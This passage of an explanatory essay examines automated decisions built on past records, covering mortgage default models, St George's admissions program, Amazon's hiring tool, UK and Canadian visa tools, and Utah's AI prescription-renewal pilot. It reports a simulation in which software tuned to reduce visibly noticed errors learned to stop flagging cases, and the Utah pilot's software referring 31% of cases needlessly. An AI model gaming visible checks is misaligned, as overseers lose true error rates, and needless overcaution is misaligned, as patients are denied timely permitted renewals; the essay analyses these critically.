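The researchers fitted a default model to loans made from 1997 to 2000, when securitisation was less common, and used it to predict defaults within two years on later loans. Of the loans made in 2004, 13.9% defaulted, but the model predicted only about 6%. For loans made in 2006, its predictions were 25.5 percentage points too low. Refitting the model with data up to 2005 only reduced the error to 15.1 points.

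If the loan officer in the earlier example stopped talking to applicants and lent to everyone with the same file, the default rate would rise from 2% to 16%. A model trained on her past loans would still predict 2%.

If an organisation's staff used to ask such questions, automating approvals makes the same change deliberately. In the final version of *The failure of models that predict failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) also describe how lenders had an incentive to make loans that looked good on the facts reported to investors, even when unreported facts suggested a worse borrower. Sales staff may do the same once they know which facts a machine checks.

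### Incentives or the economy

House prices also fell, and that would have caused defaults even if lenders had kept asking questions. Rajan and colleagues tried to separate the two causes in several ways:

- They looked at loans made before 2005. National house prices did not fall in the two years after those loans, but the model still predicted too few defaults.
- They compared loans for which borrowers had documented their income and assets with loans that had little documentation. The two kinds were common in largely the same ZIP codes, so local economic shocks should have affected both. From 2003 onwards the model did worse on loans with little documentation, where a loan officer's questions would have mattered most.
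- They gave the model the actual change in each state's house prices over the following two years, which no real forecaster could have known. About half of the error remained.
- They used loans with little documentation from the late 1990s to predict defaults on similar loans made in 1999 and 2000, before securitisation of such loans had grown much. The average error was close to zero.

The comparison by documentation is the most persuasive of these, but it assumes that both kinds of borrower were equally vulnerable to a downturn, and people who can't document their income may have less secure incomes. The test on the late 1990s is weaker because the economy was also fairly stable then.

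In *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, Kiefer and Mayock (2020) dispute the focus on incentives. They tested models on mortgages made between 2004 and 2016, including many that lenders kept or sold to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac. Private securitisation, which Rajan and his co-authors studied, collapsed around 2008, yet both traditional and machine learning models still predicted the outcomes of later loans badly. Kiefer and Mayock argue that the relationship between the facts on an application and what later happens to the borrower shifts as the economy changes.

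These results show that models can fail even when lenders' incentives don't change. They don't rule out harm from incentives before 2008, and both causes probably contributed.

The distinction matters when an organisation is deciding whether to automate. A recession would also have hurt loans that staff approved, so it is a reason to doubt human and machine forecasts alike, whereas automation itself causes the loss of screening. The remedies also differ. Kiefer and Mayock found that training on data from good and bad years made the traditional model more stable, though it did little for a random forest, a type of machine learning model. No amount of older data would make up for questions that staff no longer ask. To detect that loss, a lender would need the randomised comparison of screened and unscreened cases described earlier.

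Accuracy can also change with the economy. Becker, Bos and Roszbach (2015) found in *Bad times, good credit* that a large Swedish bank's internal ratings of business borrowers separated good risks from bad ones best in recessions and worst in good times. Accuracy measured in one period may therefore not hold in the next.

Automated lending can change the economy in which people later judge it. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan (revised 2026) found that house prices rose more where early users of Loan Prospector had a larger share of the market. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised prices by 1.8% over three years. Rising prices protect lenders, because a borrower who can't pay can usually sell the house and clear the debt. Some loans made under the new rules may therefore have looked safer than they would have in a flat market.

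The researchers also found that house prices in different places moved together more when lenders there used the same systems. About two-thirds of US mortgages made in 2023 went through Fannie Mae's or Freddie Mac's software, so a mistake in either system could affect many lenders at once.

### When a new rule makes old decisions wrong

Past decisions can become a bad guide overnight when a regulator changes a rule or its interpretation. Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, simulated this for a lender's compliance checks on whether the owners of a business customer appear on official lists or in damaging news reports. The simulation doesn't model repayment.

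Under the old rule, the software should flag a customer if a listed person holds at least 25% of the business. In one version of the change, the threshold rises to 40%. Staff were right to flag businesses in which a listed person held 35%, but the correct decision now is to clear them. If the lender tests an updated program against the old decisions, each of these correct clearances will count as a mistake.

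The remedy is to *relabel* the archive. Someone writes the new rule as code and applies it to the stored facts of each old case to get the decision that would be correct today. The lender then tests proposed changes to its software against these new labels. In the simulation, a change could go live only if it clearly reduced the type of error it was meant to fix and turned no more than 0.5% of the current software's correct decisions into errors.

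Akhtyamov ran the simulation 90 times with different rule changes and random cases. These are the results of three ways of testing proposed changes to the software:

| Test for proposed changes | Proposed | Accepted | Harmful changes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against relabelled cases | 7,449 | 144 | 0 |
| Against the old (stale) labels | 8,490 | 0 | 0 |
| By errors that staff noticed recently | 5,353 | 550 | 309 |

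When the threshold rose to 40%, the unchanged software kept wrongly flagging 28% of the customers it should have cleared. With stale labels, the test rejected every proposal, including the exactly correct program 470 times. With relabelled cases, the share of customers wrongly flagged fell to 1.9%.

Judging changes by recently noticed errors was more dangerous. In the simulation, staff reviewed every flagged customer but only 5% of those the software cleared, so they saw nearly all the false alarms and few of the missed cases. The easiest way to reduce visible errors was to stop flagging people. In 49 of the 90 runs, the software eventually missed more than 10% of the customers it should have flagged.

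All the data were artificial, and simple rules stood in for the AI agents that a real lender might use. The correct program was always among the options, so the simulation tested whether a lender could recognise a good change, not whether an AI system could invent one. There were no harmful changes under relabelling, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the cases used to check for harm were very similar to those used in the test. Relabelling can also be too strict. In the most extreme version of one rule change, the test blocked the correct program in half the runs.

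Relabelling also works only if the new rule is precise enough to write as code and the archive contains every fact the rule needs. Real archives may lack some of those facts. If a regulator starts to ask about borrowers' childcare costs and the old forms didn't record them, nobody can relabel the old cases. Akhtyamov notes that if someone encodes the rule wrongly, the software will learn the mistake. But a short written rule is much easier for people to check than thousands of old decisions.

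### What regulators require

US banking regulators replaced their main guidance on checking models on 17 April 2026. Akhtyamov reports that the new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, and that the regulators plan to ask for information about how banks use them. The guidance could therefore cover a bank's statistical credit score but not an AI agent that gathers the facts for that score. Other laws, including the ban on discrimination in lending, still apply to both.

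The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, so the duties postponed to December 2027 will cover them. Akhtyamov explains that when a system keeps learning after release, a change doesn't count as a substantial modification if the developer described it in advance and the original assessment covered it. An unforeseen change does count if it affects whether the system complies with the Act.

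This is a reason for lenders to decide before launch how they will retrain a model, relabel old cases and test the result. Documenting the procedure would make these changes easier to inspect, but a lender could follow it perfectly and still have no outcome data for the applicants it rejects.

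## Case reports and official audits of systems built on past decisions

Medical schools and visa offices, like lenders, rarely find out how the people they rejected would have done, so their records seldom show that a refusal was wrong. The best-known faults in software built on such records came to light because a lecturer happened to see a screen, a charity went to court, or people who knew about a project talked to a reporter.

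Cases like these show how a system can pass its tests and still do harm, but not how often that happens. Software that works well doesn't prompt lawsuits or news coverage, so there could be hundreds of successful systems for each notorious one. There could also be many unnoticed failures. Official audits are somewhat better evidence, because auditors usually choose a programme before knowing what they will find.

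### St George's Hospital Medical School

In the 1970s St George's, a London medical school, received 2,000 or more applications a year and rejected about three-quarters of them based on the written application alone. About 70% of the applicants it interviewed received an offer, so most applicants' chances depended on the first screening. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean, was one of the assessors and found the work slow. He studied how he and his colleagues chose, then wrote a program to imitate them, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*. He also hoped it would remove inconsistencies between assessors.

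In 1979 the program and the assessors both graded that year's applicants, and they agreed 90% to 95% of the time. Administrators took this as proof that the program could replace the assessors. By 1982 the program did all the initial screening.

But the assessors had been marking down women and people from ethnic minorities. The application form didn't ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. *A Blot on the Profession*, a March 1988 editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, stressed that the program only reproduced the assessors' existing prejudice.

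As many as 60 of 2,000 applicants a year may have lost an interview because of their race or sex. The program could have discriminated on that scale and still agreed with a perfectly fair panel 90% to 95% of the time. Suppose it rejected 60 people whom a fair panel would have interviewed, and selected 60 others instead. It would disagree with the panel about 120 applicants and agree about the other 1,880, or 94%. The comparison is rough, because the *British Medical Journal* describes the 1979 figure as a correlation with the panel's grades, which isn't quite the same as a share of matching decisions.

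Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, describes in *A racist episode* (2020) how he found the fault. In November 1986 he walked past the open door of an office where William Evans, a junior administrator, was processing applications, and saw questions about gender and ethnicity on the screen. He asked Evans to enter the applicant as a white man. The program gave a score of 19, which was low enough for an interview. When Evans entered the same applicant as a non-white woman, the score rose to 37, which meant rejection. The 18-point gap equals the sum of two penalties that IEEE Spectrum reports from the later inquiry, which were 15 points for a non-European name and an average of 3 for being a woman.

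The next day Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke wrote to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced the Race Relations Act. In 1988 the Commission found that the school had broken the Act. St George's tried to contact the applicants it might have treated unfairly, and offered places to three it had rejected.

Other staff had seen the problem earlier. Evans raised it in 1984, and his manager told him to keep it confidential, "lest Dr Collier should hear of it". Internal reviewers also noticed that the program gave weight to names and birthplaces. Franglen assured them that these rules came from data on earlier admissions and would make little difference. He used the rules' origin in past decisions to defend them, when it should have led someone to ask whether those decisions were fair.

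Comparing St George's with its rivals would not have exposed the problem either. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. Judging fairness also requires knowing how many people from each group applied, because a school that unfairly rejects many minority applicants can still admit more of them than its rivals if more apply.

Automation made the discrimination at St George's easier to prove, because Collier could change two answers and see whether the score changed. Nobody could run that test on a human assessor, who would remember having just read the same file. Collier also didn't need to know how the rejected applicants would have performed as doctors, because the law forbade the school to penalise race even if race predicted performance. An organisation can run the same test before it adopts a model, by changing a fact that shouldn't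 matter and checking whether the output changes. It also has to change everything that hints at that fact, which at St George's included the applicant's name.

### Amazon's hiring tool

Hints are harder to find when a model reads free text. Amazon began building software to rate job applicants from one to five stars in 2014. Dastin (2018) described the project for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, based on interviews with five people who knew about it. A team in Edinburgh built 500 models, each for a particular job and location, and trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The résumés came from ten years of applications, in which Amazon hoped to find the pattern of a good recruit.

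By 2015 Amazon had realised that the tool favoured men for software and other technical jobs. The tool marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates from two women's colleges. It also favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which are more common on male engineers' résumés. Amazon corrected how the models treated the terms it knew about, but couldn't rule out bias from other terms. It had disbanded the team by early 2017.

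Dastin attributes the bias to the fact that most of the archived résumés came from men, but that may not be enough to explain it. Suppose 1,000 men and 100 women applied, and the company hired 10% of each group. A model that predicted who got hired would have no basis for penalising the word "women's", because women were hired at the same rate as men. But a model that scored résumés by their similarity to a typical recruit's would penalise it, since 100 of the 110 recruits were men.

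Dastin doesn't report what Amazon's models were meant to predict. They may have copied sexist recruiters, as people often say the case proves, or they may have treated the most common kind of applicant as the best kind, which could happen even if the recruiters had been fair.

Besides being biased, the tool often recommended unqualified people, and Dastin's sources described its results as almost random. Even ten years of files may have held very little evidence for each thing the models had to learn. With so many models and terms, many words probably appeared in only a handful of résumés for any one job, so coincidences could have looked like patterns.

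Amazon's specialists found the bias in its recruiting tool three years before the public heard about it. The company told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but it didn't dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. Rachel Goodman, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, told Reuters that suing an employer over such software could be extremely hard, because applicants might never know that the employer had used it.

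Derek Mobley avoided that difficulty by suing the software supplier, Workday. He says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through its software and that employers rejected him every time. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let his age discrimination claim proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over could join. The ruling didn't decide whether the software discriminates, and Workday denies that it does. *Mobley v. Workday* is only indirectly about past decisions, because the age claim relies on disparate impact, a rule under which a practice can be unlawful because of its effect on a group, whatever the intention. Mobley therefore doesn't have to prove that the software learned its selection criteria from old hiring records.

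### The UK visa streaming tool

In 2015 the UK Home Office introduced the Streaming Tool, which rated visa applications red, amber or green. UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020) explains that officers had to spend longer on red applications and justify any approval to a more senior officer. About 99.5% of green applications succeeded, compared with 48.59% of red ones.

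Those success rates can't show how well the tool told strong applications from weak ones, because the officers knew the ratings, and the ratings changed the work involved in approving an application. Some red applications failed because they were weak, but others may have failed because an officer expected to find problems or didn't want to defend an approval to her boss.

The Home Office kept a list of nationalities whose applicants automatically received a red rating. It could add a nationality that had accumulated enough "adverse events", such as visitors overstaying or working illegally. Visa refusals also counted as adverse events, so when a red rating contributed to a refusal, that refusal could help justify red ratings for later applicants of the same nationality.

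A hypothetical example using the published success rates shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose two nationalities each send 1,000 applicants, of whom 10 would overstay if admitted. The first nationality is rated green. Officers refuse 5 of its applicants and about 10 overstay, which makes 15 adverse events. The second is rated red, and officers refuse 514. If the refusals are unrelated to who would overstay, about 5 of those admitted do so, which makes 519 adverse events. The second nationality now looks about 35 times as risky as the first, although applicants from both were equally likely to overstay. If the Home Office had counted only overstays, the second nationality would have had fewer adverse events than the first, about 5 compared with 10.

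The Home Office never disclosed how much weight the tool gave to each factor, so outsiders don't know how large the real effect was. Visitors of some nationalities may also have overstayed more often. The Home Office could have checked this by counting overstays per visitor admitted and leaving refusals out.

The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, challenged the tool in court in 2020 with help from the campaign group Foxglove. In *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm*, Foxglove says it recognised the feedback loop from research on predictive policing in the United States. According to Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020), the charity's barristers argued that the loop made the tool irrational, which is a ground for overturning a government decision in English law. They also argued that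 using nationality was unlawful race discrimination.

Official inspectors had spotted part of the problem three years earlier. Neal (2023), in *An inspection of visit visa operations*, recounts that inspectors in 2017 were concerned that the tool might become "a de facto decision-making tool". They also found that the Home Office's checks did not account for confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes.

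The Home Office denied that the tool discriminated, but withdrew it in August 2020, before a hearing. Foxglove calls this the first successful judicial review of a British government algorithm. The campaigners got what they wanted, but no court ruled on whether the tool was unlawful.

Staff then sorted visit applications by hand, using four criteria: recent travel or residence, the cost of the trip relative to income, steady employment, and a planned stay of less than a month. Applications that met at least three went to a junior officer as "non-complex". Past decisions still mattered a little, because one way to meet the travel criterion was to have visited the UK or Ireland in the previous five years, and an earlier wrongful refusal by the UK might have prevented such a visit.

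In October 2021 the Home Office brought back a list of nationalities whose applications would be examined more closely, this time alongside the new criteria, and a month later it partly automated the sorting. In early 2023 David Neal, then the chief inspector of borders and immigration, found that the system appeared to comply with equality law. His inspectors, whose work included reviewing 100 randomly chosen applications, concluded that officers generally decided applications on their individual merits. But he found too little routine checking of the sorting and recommended regular reviews of the risk profiles behind it.

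### How Canada approves routine applications

Canada's immigration department, IRCC, openly makes the argument from past approvals. Most of its tools, like the one for visitor records, use fixed if-then rules to approve eligibility (for example, that a couple meets the conditions for sponsorship) in cases that IRCC considers "very likely to be approved by an officer". An officer still assesses admissibility, including criminal and security checks, and may overturn the tool's approval when making the final decision.

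A few systems can approve the whole application. They handle electronic travel authorisations and some applications under the emergency travel programme for Ukrainians. IRCC states that officers wrote all the rules in these systems.

When IRCC derives rules from data, its software scans earlier files to estimate how likely officers would be to approve a similar one. Staff review the rules before anyone uses them, and the software can't change them. It therefore can't create a feedback loop on its own, but one could still develop if staff later rebuilt the rules from files the software had approved.

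The rule that the tools may never refuse an application or recommend refusal protects applicants. The St George's program could reject someone outright, whereas the worst direct effect of an approve-only tool is that an officer decides the application instead.

An applicant whom the tool does not approve could still suffer if the officer treats the missing approval as a warning, as critics said British officers did with red ratings. IRCC trains officers not to do this, but it cannot tell from the refusal rate alone whether the training works. If the tool removes the easiest applications, officers will refuse a larger share of the rest even if they judge every file exactly as before. IRCC would have to compare similar applications from before and after the tool's introduction.

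Approve-only automation also does nothing to prevent wrong approvals. IRCC relies on the officer who makes the final decision and on its quality checks to prevent them.

### What the quality check measures

IRCC's model for International Experience Canada, a work-permit programme mainly for young people, uses no machine learning. Its rules come from the legal and programme requirements that officers already applied, so it didn't need to learn from past decisions. Data scientists at Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, reviewed the model before its launch in November 2023. IRCC's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model* reports that they found it highly accurate and had no significant concerns, though they relied on documents that IRCC supplied.

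The reviewers warned about automation bias. An officer who knows that the tool has approved an applicant's eligibility might be less strict about admissibility and the final decision. This matters because IRCC presents the officer's decision as a safeguard against the tool's mistakes.

In response, IRCC said it would pick a random sample of applications twice a week for full manual assessment. It also left the model's rules out of the officers' user manual. The sample is the stronger protection, since an officer may trust the tool without knowing why it approved an application.

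The sample measures whether officers agree with the tool. IRCC set the same aim for an earlier tool used on applications from spouses and partners living in Canada. According to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Processing Applications for Permanent Residence* (2023), the quality plan was meant to verify that the tool "produced the same decision that an officer would".

Such a check can catch rules that are looser than officers' own standards, but not mistakes that officers also make. Suppose two people stage a marriage so that one can settle in Canada, and their papers look genuine. If the tool and the reviewing officer both approve their eligibility, IRCC records a success.

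IRCC has a reasonable defence. Immigration law sets the criteria and officers apply them, so in many cases the right decision is the one a careful officer would reach. If the question is whether an applicant has the right nationality for a programme, agreement with a careful officer is close to proof that the decision is right. The defence is weaker when eligibility depends on whether a relationship is genuine or whether a visitor will leave on time. For those questions, IRCC would learn more by following up some approvals and checking how often its reviewing officers notice a bad file.

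Another IRCC system does use evidence of actual wrongdoing. The Integrity Trends Analysis Tool, launched in 2023, searches for patterns in cases where officers confirmed that someone had tried to misuse a programme, for instance with forged documents. Staff use these patterns to choose new applications for extra verification. The tool's results don't go directly to the officers who decide those applications, which should reduce the risk that a flag alone leads to a refusal.

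Confirmed fraud is much better evidence than a past approval, but it covers only the fraud that officers found. If they then look hardest for the same kinds of fraud, they will mostly find more of them, as in the policing urn. Full reviews of random applications give IRCC a chance to discover other kinds, if officers verify the documents rather than just read them.

### The effect on everyone else

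A tool that can only approve applications can also affect people whose applications it doesn't approve. In April 2021, IRCC introduced one for spouses and partners in Canada, intending it to shorten waits for everyone by freeing officers to work on the other applications.

The Auditor General found that IRCC had not checked whether this happened. These are the figures from the audit, which covered 2022:

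| How IRCC assessed eligibility | Average processing time | Applications finalised | Applications still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatically | 7.7 months | 67% | 33% |
| By an officer | 9.5 months | 51% | 49% |

The gap in average times may understate the difference. If the averages cover only finished applications, as such figures usually do, they leave out the people still waiting, and the group that officers assessed had more of them.

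Nationality made a large difference too. The tool sent almost all applications from Haitian citizens to officers, and these applicants waited twice as long for a final decision. Applicants from India and South Korea received automatic approval more often and waited less than average.

The audit doesn't prove that the tool made anyone wait longer. The Auditor General acknowledged that the applications sent to officers might be more complex, and without the tool those applicants might have waited even longer. But IRCC hadn't examined how much of the gap complexity explained. It also knew that staff were finalising the automatically approved applications faster to meet higher admission targets, while others fell behind. Finishing files that a tool has already partly completed is the quickest way to reach such a target. IRCC had no plan to narrow the gap between the two groups.

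IRCC agreed with the recommendation to examine the disparities and reduce them where possible. In *PACP* (2023), its briefing note for Parliament's public accounts committee, the department maintained that it had been monitoring the tool. This may be consistent with the audit, because IRCC could have been checking the tool's decisions without checking its effect on waiting times. IRCC promised a report on waiting times by January 2024 and, if extra staff could help, a plan by April 2024.

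The department also argued that the tool doesn't directly lengthen waits, since it neither puts applications on hold nor moves routine ones to the front. That is true of the software, but the Auditor General criticized how IRCC assigned its staff. The tool had made some applications quicker to finish, and IRCC hadn't moved enough officers to the others to keep waits roughly equal.

The briefing note lists reasons an application might need an officer, including missing information, dependent children, and birth or marriage certificates from regions that officers see less often. The last reason reflects a general weakness of archives of past decisions. If few earlier applicants came from a country, there is little evidence of what a routine application from there looks like. A cautious tool will send applicants from that country to an officer even if they are no riskier than anyone else. That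 is sensible when the alternative is a wrong approval, but it gives applicants from familiar countries faster service.

In May 2024, IRCC introduced two more tools, for spouses and partners applying from overseas, so it now uses automatic eligibility approvals across the whole spousal programme. The February 2026 briefing for the minister describes this expansion and repeats that automation lets officers focus on complex cases. It does not give current waiting times for those cases, stating only that complexity "will always be a key factor" in processing times.

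### Employment insurance claims that the model expects not to change

Canada's employment insurance system pays benefits to people who have lost their jobs. When new information arrives about a claim, such as a corrected employment record from a former employer, an officer may have to recalculate the benefit, though many recalculations leave it unchanged. The system has generated about 300,000 recalculations a year since 2013, and more than 1.7 million at the peak during the pandemic.

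Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a random forest model that reduces this backlog. For each claim that has ended or gone dormant, the model predicts whether a recalculation would raise the benefit rate, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department can then close the cases for which the model predicts no change and give the rest to officers.

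This is a better use of an archive of past decisions than most, because the model predicts the result of a recalculation, which normally has a right answer in a way that a hiring decision doesn't. An officer who does the recalculation can show that the model was wrong.

The department's evidence is that the model "accurately identifies claims with no change in benefits" 90% of the time. That could mean at least two things. Suppose there are 100,000 recalculations, of which 80,000 would change nothing, 10,000 would raise the benefit and 10,000 would lower it:

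| What the 90% could mean | What the model would do | Increases it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| It recognises 90% of the claims that wouldn't change | It correctly closes 72,000 of the 80,000 | Anywhere from none to all 10,000 |
| 90% of the claims it marks as "no change" are correct | If it closes 80,000, it closes 8,000 wrongly | Anywhere from none to 8,000 |

On the first reading, the figure gives no information about missed increases. On the second, it limits the total number of mistakes but doesn't separate claimants who lose money from those the government overpays. It also needs to be compared with the result of closing every case without looking. In this example, that would be right 80% of the time, so 90% would be a modest improvement.

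The department recognises that the worst case is a missed increase. Yet it rates the likely effect on people's finances as "little to no impact" and describes the effects as reversible and brief, though someone who needed the money while out of work may not find them brief. It supports both descriptions with a paragraph about reducing the backlog, which it also uses to answer several other questions on the form.

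A missed increase can be corrected only if somebody notices it. Officers will recalculate if a claimant asks about her file, and she can challenge the decision. But the government's rules put this system at the lowest of four impact levels, where the department doesn't have to notify the people affected. The claim has already ended or gone dormant, so the claimant isn't expecting a payment. To ask the right question, she would have to know that the department had received new information and suspect that it entitled her to more.

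Closing a recalculation as "no change" has the same effect as refusing an increase, except that nobody tells the claimant. Without complaints, the department could easily conclude that the model was working. The immigration tools don't have this problem, because people who don't get automatic approval still get an officer's decision.

Its main protection is that officers also spot-check a random sample of the claims that the model predicts will not change. The department can estimate the error rate from these checks if it records missed increases separately and checks enough claims. If 1% of closed claims should have led to an increase, a check of 300 would find about three. The department could also write to people when it closes their recalculations and tell them how to ask for a review. Some would ask needlessly, which would bring back part of the work the model was meant to save, but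 claimants who were owed money would have a chance to find out.

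## Staged trials and random audits of automatic approval

An organisation whose old records can't justify automation can collect better evidence through a *staged trial*. It runs the software on new cases while people check its decisions, and cuts back the checking as evidence builds up. The trial can supply information that most archives lack, such as a second opinion on each case and outcomes for cases that nobody screened.

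### From silent running to random audits

The safest first stage is *silent running*, also called shadow mode. The software decides every new case, but staff don't see its answers and go on deciding as before. The software's answers therefore don't affect applicants, and staff can't inflate the agreement rate by following them.

Suppose an insurer runs software silently on 10,000 new claims. Staff pay 9,700 and refuse 300. The software would pay 9,500 of the claims that staff paid and 40 of those they refused. The insurer will investigate the 40, and it might find that staff were right to refuse 30 of them.

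The insurer should also investigate a random sample of the 9,500 claims that both staff and software would pay. If it examines 300 and finds 3 that it shouldn't have paid, there are probably about 95 such claims among the 9,500. Because this estimate rests on only three claims, the true number could be anywhere from about 20 to 275. The insurer would find none of them if it looked only at disagreements, because staff and software made the same mistake.

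Silent running can't show what happens when human review stops, because claimants still know that people read their claims. Later stages let the software's decisions take effect and gradually reduce the checking:

| Stage | What it can test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Whether the software would approve cases that staff refuse, and whether new cases resemble the archived ones | How people behave once nobody reviews their cases |
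| Review of every decision before it takes effect | Whether a careful person would decide the same way, if reviewers judge each case before seeing the software's answer | Mistakes that reviewers and software share |
| Review of every decision afterwards | What happens when nobody can step in first | Failures too rare to show up in the number of cases reviewed |
| Random audits | Whether failures stay rare as applicants, rules and the software change | Failures that auditors can't recognise |

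These stages correspond to most of the validity conditions set out earlier. They won't help an organisation that records the wrong outcome, such as one that counts complaints when the people harmed don't know they have anything to complain about.

### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

Utah is running a staged trial of prescription renewals with Doctronic, a company that offers a health chatbot and video visits with doctors. In January 2026 the state began letting Doctronic's software take part in renewing prescriptions, by promising not to enforce some licensing rules against it. The state has published much of the paperwork, including the terms, which are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. Despite the title, the state and the company signed this agreement in October 2025.

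Doctronic's proposal, attached to the agreement, relies partly on the argument from past approvals. The company wrote that refill requests for many long-term medicines "follow a routine pattern", and that doctors often renew them without contacting the patient or after a standard set of questions. It also cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, co-written by both of its founders. The software's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, but its leading diagnosis matched in only 81%. So in nearly all the cases where the diagnoses differed, the treatment plans still counted as matching. Either the treatment rarely depended on the diagnosis or the comparison was lenient. Urgent care also differs from renewing a prescription that someone has taken for years.

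The agreement covers 192 drugs, including common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression, as well as birth control pills, vitamins and melatonin. It also covers some riskier drugs, including the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, the steroid prednisone, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. The software may only renew existing prescriptions, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not renew controlled substances, start a new drug or change a dose.

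A patient proves her identity and photographs the label of her medicine. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacy records, and asks about her condition, side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent tests. It then recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see when a renewal came from an AI system and can send it back to a doctor.

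Human review shrinks in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal decision before the prescription goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every decision afterwards.
3. After that, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The company also analyses the cases passed to doctors every quarter, and reviews clinical outcomes once a year.

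The agreement has no silent stage and doesn't require doctors to reach their own decision before they see the software's. It lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often doctors agree with the software, but it doesn't set a score that the company must reach to move from one phase to the next.

Utah was stricter with Legion, a company that runs a similar pilot for psychiatric drugs. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the agreement rate between doctors and Legion's software must exceed 98% in the first 250 requests and 99% in the next 1,000. But passing the first stage wouldn't show that the true disagreement rate is below 2%. Legion could pass with four disagreements in 250 requests, and by the method behind the 3/n rule, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6%.

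### 250 patients in total, or per drug class?

Accounts differ on how many cases doctors must review in the first phase. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), citing Politico, puts the number at 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The agreement requires review for the first 250 patients in total, and *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, interprets it the same way. Doctronic may have promised reporters more review than the agreement requires.

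The drug list has nine classes, so the version in Axios would mean up to 2,250 reviewed prescriptions. The extra reviews would matter most for the riskier classes. Blood thinners and related drugs make up only five of the 192 entries, so if patients were spread evenly across the list, six or seven of the first 250 would be renewing one. Seven reviews without an error can't rule out an error rate of 35%.

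Even for the list as a whole, 250 clean cases prove fairly little. By the 3/n rule, the upper limit on the rate of bad renewals is 3/250, or 1.2%. At that rate, 100,000 renewals would include 1,200 bad ones. A clean second phase would lower the limit to 3/1,250, or 0.24%.

The 3/n rule assumes that decisions are independent, whereas the agreement counts patients. Doctors will review more than 250 decisions because some patients renew several prescriptions, but one patient's renewals aren't independent of each other. If she forgets to mention her kidney disease, the software could get all her renewals wrong.

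### The five-month results

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months of its pilot. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first doctor to review each recommendation agreed with 91% of them, and either that doctor or a second one found renewal appropriate for 97% of them.

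The agreement rate rose from 91% to 97% after a second review that could only raise it. Out of every 100 renewals that the software recommended, the first doctor accepted 91 and wanted more information, such as a lab result, about the other 9. A second doctor looked at those 9 and accepted about 6, which makes 97. No second doctor looked at the 91 that the first had accepted, so the review could not turn any agreements into disagreements.

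Suppose second doctors had reviewed all 100 renewals and questioned 9, as the first doctors did. They questioned 3 that the first doctors had also questioned, so the other 6 would have been among the 91 that the first doctors accepted. At least one doctor would then have questioned 15 of the renewals, and both would have accepted 85. The same judgements therefore give an acceptance rate of 97% if one doctor's acceptance is enough and 85% if both must accept.

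The 97% figure is partly defensible, because competent doctors often differ and it may be fair to accept a renewal that at least one of them would have made. But the second doctors questioned about a third of the disputed renewals, while the first doctors questioned 9% of all renewals, so the first doctors' doubts weren't just random.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides, which the AI office presented to the state's medical board, report among the early data that doctors agree with the software as often as they agree with each other. This fits the calculation above, in which two doctors would agree on 88 of 100 renewals and a doctor and the software on 91. But it is less reassuring than it seems, because software that always gives the usual answer can match doctors more often than another doctor would. If both pilots count agreement in the same way, neither 91% nor 97% would meet the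 98% that Utah requires of Legion.

A doctor's request for a lab result doesn't show that a renewal was dangerous. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status note, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, recorded no serious safety incidents at about three months. Doctronic had rated the risk in the disputed cases as minor to moderate at most on a published scale, but this was the company's own rating. Doctors also had to authorise every renewal, so the lack of incidents is evidence about the software and the doctors together. Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

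The software passed the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that doctors found this appropriate in 69% of those cases and too cautious in 31%. The state's AI office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and wrote that it was in no hurry to reduce it.

Adam Oskowitz, a founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could adjust the software to approve more requests. Part of the evidence from the first phase would then no longer apply. These percentages imply that out of 1,000 requests, the software passed on about 87 needlessly and 193 rightly. A looser version should approve the 87, but it may also approve some of the 193. We can't tell from the first phase how many, because the old version never approved any of them. Doctronic would need to run the new version silently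 on those 280 cases or put it through full review again.

### What the reviewing doctors can't see

The doctors judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the software had gathered. If the software doesn't ask about something relevant, or the patient leaves it out, the doctor and the software will probably make the same mistake, and the trial will count it as agreement.

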